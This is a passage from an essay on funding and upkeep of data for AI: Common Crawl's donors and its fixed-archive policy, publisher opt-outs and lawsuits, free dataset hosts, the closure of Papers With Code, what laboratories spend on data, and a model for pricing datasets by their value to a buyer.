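AI companies provided much of the increase. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The two gifts were 39 per cent of its revenue that year. Grantable records $500,000 from the Elbaz foundation in 2024, about a third of that year's revenue.

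People disagree about how much Common Crawl now depends on AI companies. In a letter to Common Crawl, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), the publishers' association News Media Alliance calculated that more than 60 per cent of donations in 2024 came from donors with direct or close links to leading AI companies or data brokers. The association is a critic of Common Crawl, and "close links" can be interpreted broadly. It counted the Schmidt Foundation, for example, because of its benefactor's history at Google and interest in AI. But the figure is compatible with the tax data, since the Elbaz grant accounts for most of the remaining donations.

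Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, describes donations from AI companies and other recent supporters as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs" in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), and denies that any donor controls what Common Crawl collects or removes. But sixty per cent of revenue in 2024 would be about $880,000, or two thirds of that year's expenses.

Skrenta told *The Atlantic* that running Common Crawl costs millions of dollars, which is more than the expenses in its accounts. Free storage may explain part of the gap, because Amazon hosts the archive under a programme that sponsors open data. At a typical commercial price of roughly two cents per gigabyte a month, storing 9 petabytes would cost over $2 million a year. Counting that as an operating cost would make the cash gifts look smaller by comparison, but it would also add Amazon, another AI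 developer, to the major supporters.

Publishers want their articles removed from Common Crawl, while AI developers benefit if the archive stays complete, and only the developers help to pay for it. Their funding could influence Common Crawl's decisions, although none of this shows that donors have told it what to do. If donors with links to AI had withdrawn after 2024, the remaining income would have been about $590,000, close to what Common Crawl spent in 2023. It could probably have survived with fewer staff, provided Amazon kept storing the files.

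### Why Common Crawl doesn't edit its archive

Common Crawl stores web pages in a standard archive format and doesn't change the files after publication, so everyone who downloads a particular month's crawl gets the same data. When staff find a technical fault, they publish a notice. According to one notice, crawls before March 2025 cut off any page larger than about one megabyte, and later crawls have a limit of five megabytes. Researchers can then allow for the fault and still repeat earlier work.

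The same policy makes withdrawal very difficult. When a publisher objects, Common Crawl leaves the site out of future crawls and hides its pages from the public search tools, but the text stays in the old files. Some members of the News Media Alliance said they had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier, without success. PPC Land reported that *The Atlantic* found more than 1,000 websites for which the search tool wrongly showed no captures in several crawls. At least one publisher had taken this to mean its pages were gone. Skrenta denies misleading anyone and attributes such results to the way the index works.

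Common Crawl publishes a list of websites whose owners have opted out. The News Media Alliance complains that the page has no instruction to avoid those sites' older pages. Common Crawl could add a clear notice and a file that users could run to filter those pages out. This would help users respect the objections while leaving the archive's versions unchanged. LAION did something similar when it let people compare the old and new editions of its image list. The costs would be modest, though Common Crawl couldn't force anyone to use the filter.

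Lawsuits may now threaten Common Crawl more than a shortage of money does. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported in April that CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 publishers opting out. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in June another trade body demanded that Common Crawl stop copying its members' protected articles and delete those already in the archive. Even without a court case, the archive will represent the web less well as more news sites block it. Anyone can still download it free, including historians and linguists not involved in the dispute.

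### Free hosts and a catalogue that closed

Hugging Face and Kaggle let people upload and download public datasets for free. Hugging Face earns money from subscriptions and computing services, and Google has owned Kaggle since 2017. Free hosting benefits both companies by attracting users who may later become paying customers.

This covers storage, which is often the cheaper part of upkeep, but leaves the labour to whoever uploaded the data. On Hugging Face, a user who finds an error can submit a corrected file, but only the dataset's owner can accept it. If the owner has stopped reading messages, the user can upload a separate copy. Other people then have to work out which copy to trust, as they do with German Credit. A host could reduce this problem by marking datasets whose owners no longer respond and letting users nominate a new steward.

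Neither host could realistically check all its datasets. Spending one hour on each of Hugging Face's roughly one million public datasets would take about 500 people a year, at 2,000 hours each. But one employee could spend three working days a year on each of the 82 datasets that accounted for most downloads in 2023, at very little expense to the company.

A company can end a free service abruptly, as Meta did when it closed Papers With Code in July 2025. The catalogue linked papers to their code, datasets and results, and volunteers could edit the entries. Meta, then called Facebook, had taken it over in 2019. The company doesn't seem to have explained the closure in any detail. Hugging Face then offered a page of popular recent papers as a partial successor, and people who had saved the catalogue's data could still share it.

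The closure removed warnings about withdrawn datasets and made research on upkeep harder. Anyone updating Koch and colleagues' figures on how concentrated dataset use is will have to collect much of the evidence again. The volunteers had no say in the closure, even though much of the catalogue's usefulness came from their unpaid work. A company that takes over a shared resource could at least commit to giving a year's notice and handing the resource over to a new host.

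### What AI laboratories spend on data

The spending plans of the largest AI developers are the strongest evidence against a general shortage of money for data. The technology news site The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion on data that year, including pay for human experts, and about $8 billion in 2030. It also reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion within a year on simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise tasks. These figures come from journalists' reporting on company plans, not from audited accounts, and are more than a year old.

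The market for expert labour makes sums of this size plausible. If the roughly 30,000 professionals who work through Mercor each week averaged ten hours at $50 an hour, their pay would come to about $780 million a year. Mercor is one of several such companies.

Developers also buy licences for existing text. Reddit disclosed in 2024 that it had signed data contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Many owners of text are still suing instead. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) tracks both deals and lawsuits, and its November headline was about American newspapers suing the software company Brave and Canadian publishers suing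 Anthropic.

A billion dollars would pay for the American centre of the Protein Data Bank for more than 130 years at its 2023 costs, or for Common Crawl for about 750 years at its 2024 expenses. Data was a serious expense for OpenAI, which shows that some companies will pay for it. The company still spent more on models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and training.

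These figures don't separate new data from upkeep. A developer probably keeps careful records of what it trained each model on, because otherwise it couldn't tell why one model did better than another. OpenAI's repeated audits of coding tests suggest that developers will pay for careful checking when the results matter to them. But the companies in Gopinath and colleagues' interviews show that a commercial motive doesn't guarantee good upkeep.

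Outsiders can't judge how well the laboratories maintain and document their private datasets. The summaries required by European and Californian law describe training data only broadly and don't list versions or known errors. Someone who finds a mistake in a public dataset can point to the exact line, but a chatbot user who gets a wrong answer because of an error in private data can report only the answer, not its cause. Only the company can correct the data, and another laboratory may pay experts to solve the same problem again.

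The cases also differ in their age and in what users can do about an error:

| Data or service | Who pays | Started | Who has access | How errors get corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic Data Consortium | Members and licensees; sponsors for much new data | 1992 | Members, licensees and a few students | Staff make small fixes and issue new editions |
| MLCommons datasets | The consortium's members | 2020 | Anyone | The working group promises upkeep but gives no procedure |
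| Wikipedia | Mostly donors; Enterprise customers provide 4 per cent | 2001 | Anyone; customers get faster delivery | Anyone can edit |
| Common Crawl | A family foundation, AI companies and other donors; Amazon stores the files | 2008 | Anyone | Staff publish notices and leave old files unchanged |
| Common Voice | Mozilla and outside funders | 2017 | Anyone who accepts the terms | Volunteers check recordings, and Mozilla issues new versions |
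| Hugging Face and Kaggle | The host pays for storage, the uploader for upkeep | 2016 and 2010 | Anyone, for public datasets | The uploader decides |
| Papers With Code | Meta, from 2019 | 2018; closed 2025 | Anyone, until it closed | Volunteers could edit |
| Laboratories' private data | The developer | Varies | The developer | Not public |

### Pricing data by its value to a model

Laboratories and data owners mostly negotiate prices in secret. *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing the price on how much a dataset improves the buyer's model. Existing methods for measuring this include the influence function, which estimates how a model's answers would change if a particular example had more or less weight in training.

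In their framework, a buyer will pay no more than the extra value the dataset brings, and no more than it has left in its budget. Its highest acceptable price is therefore the smaller of those two amounts. The seller knows these limits and chooses the price *p* that maximises

profit = *p* × (number of buyers at that price) − cost of making the dataset.

Suppose one developer would gain 100,000 from a medical dataset but has only 60,000 left to spend, while another would gain 40,000 and has plenty of money. Only the first would buy at 60,000, but both would buy at 40,000, which would earn the seller 80,000 instead of 60,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best price always equals the most that some buyer is willing and able to pay, because charging slightly less would lose money without gaining a customer.

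A price of this kind could reward careful preparation. If correcting the labels raised the second developer's gain to 50,000, the seller could charge each developer 50,000 and take 100,000 in total. Any correction costing less than the extra 20,000 in revenue would be worth making. Once both developers own the files, however, the seller gains from a correction only if the developers pay for updates, as LDC's subscribers in effect do.

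Zhang and colleagues also argue that buyers shouldn't use their bargaining power to force the price down, because underpaid sellers may leave the market. In their model, each low payment makes a seller less likely to return. If 80 per cent of sellers return after each low payment, about a third remain after five rounds. A buyer that underpays saves money at first but later runs short of data. Their simulations, which use datasets of mathematics problems, medical questions and physical reasoning, support this pattern. In the simulations, buyers also get better models for their money when they choose data by its estimated value.

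The result about underpayment depends heavily on the assumption that sellers leave. Annotators in the Egyptian survey mostly worked out of financial necessity, and people in that position may accept low pay for a long time. A large publisher can leave much more easily, so the argument fits licences for news archives better than piecework.

Another difficulty is that the model assumes everyone knows what the data is worth to everyone else. A real laboratory would have to reveal how much a dataset improved its machine learning model, which would be valuable to competitors. It would also have to let someone test the data before buying it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could estimate the data's value, but both sides would have to trust it with their secrets.

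Even a perfect estimate of how much data improves a model would leave out some kinds of upkeep. Grömping's new code table doesn't change a program's predictions, so a price based on that estimate would be zero.
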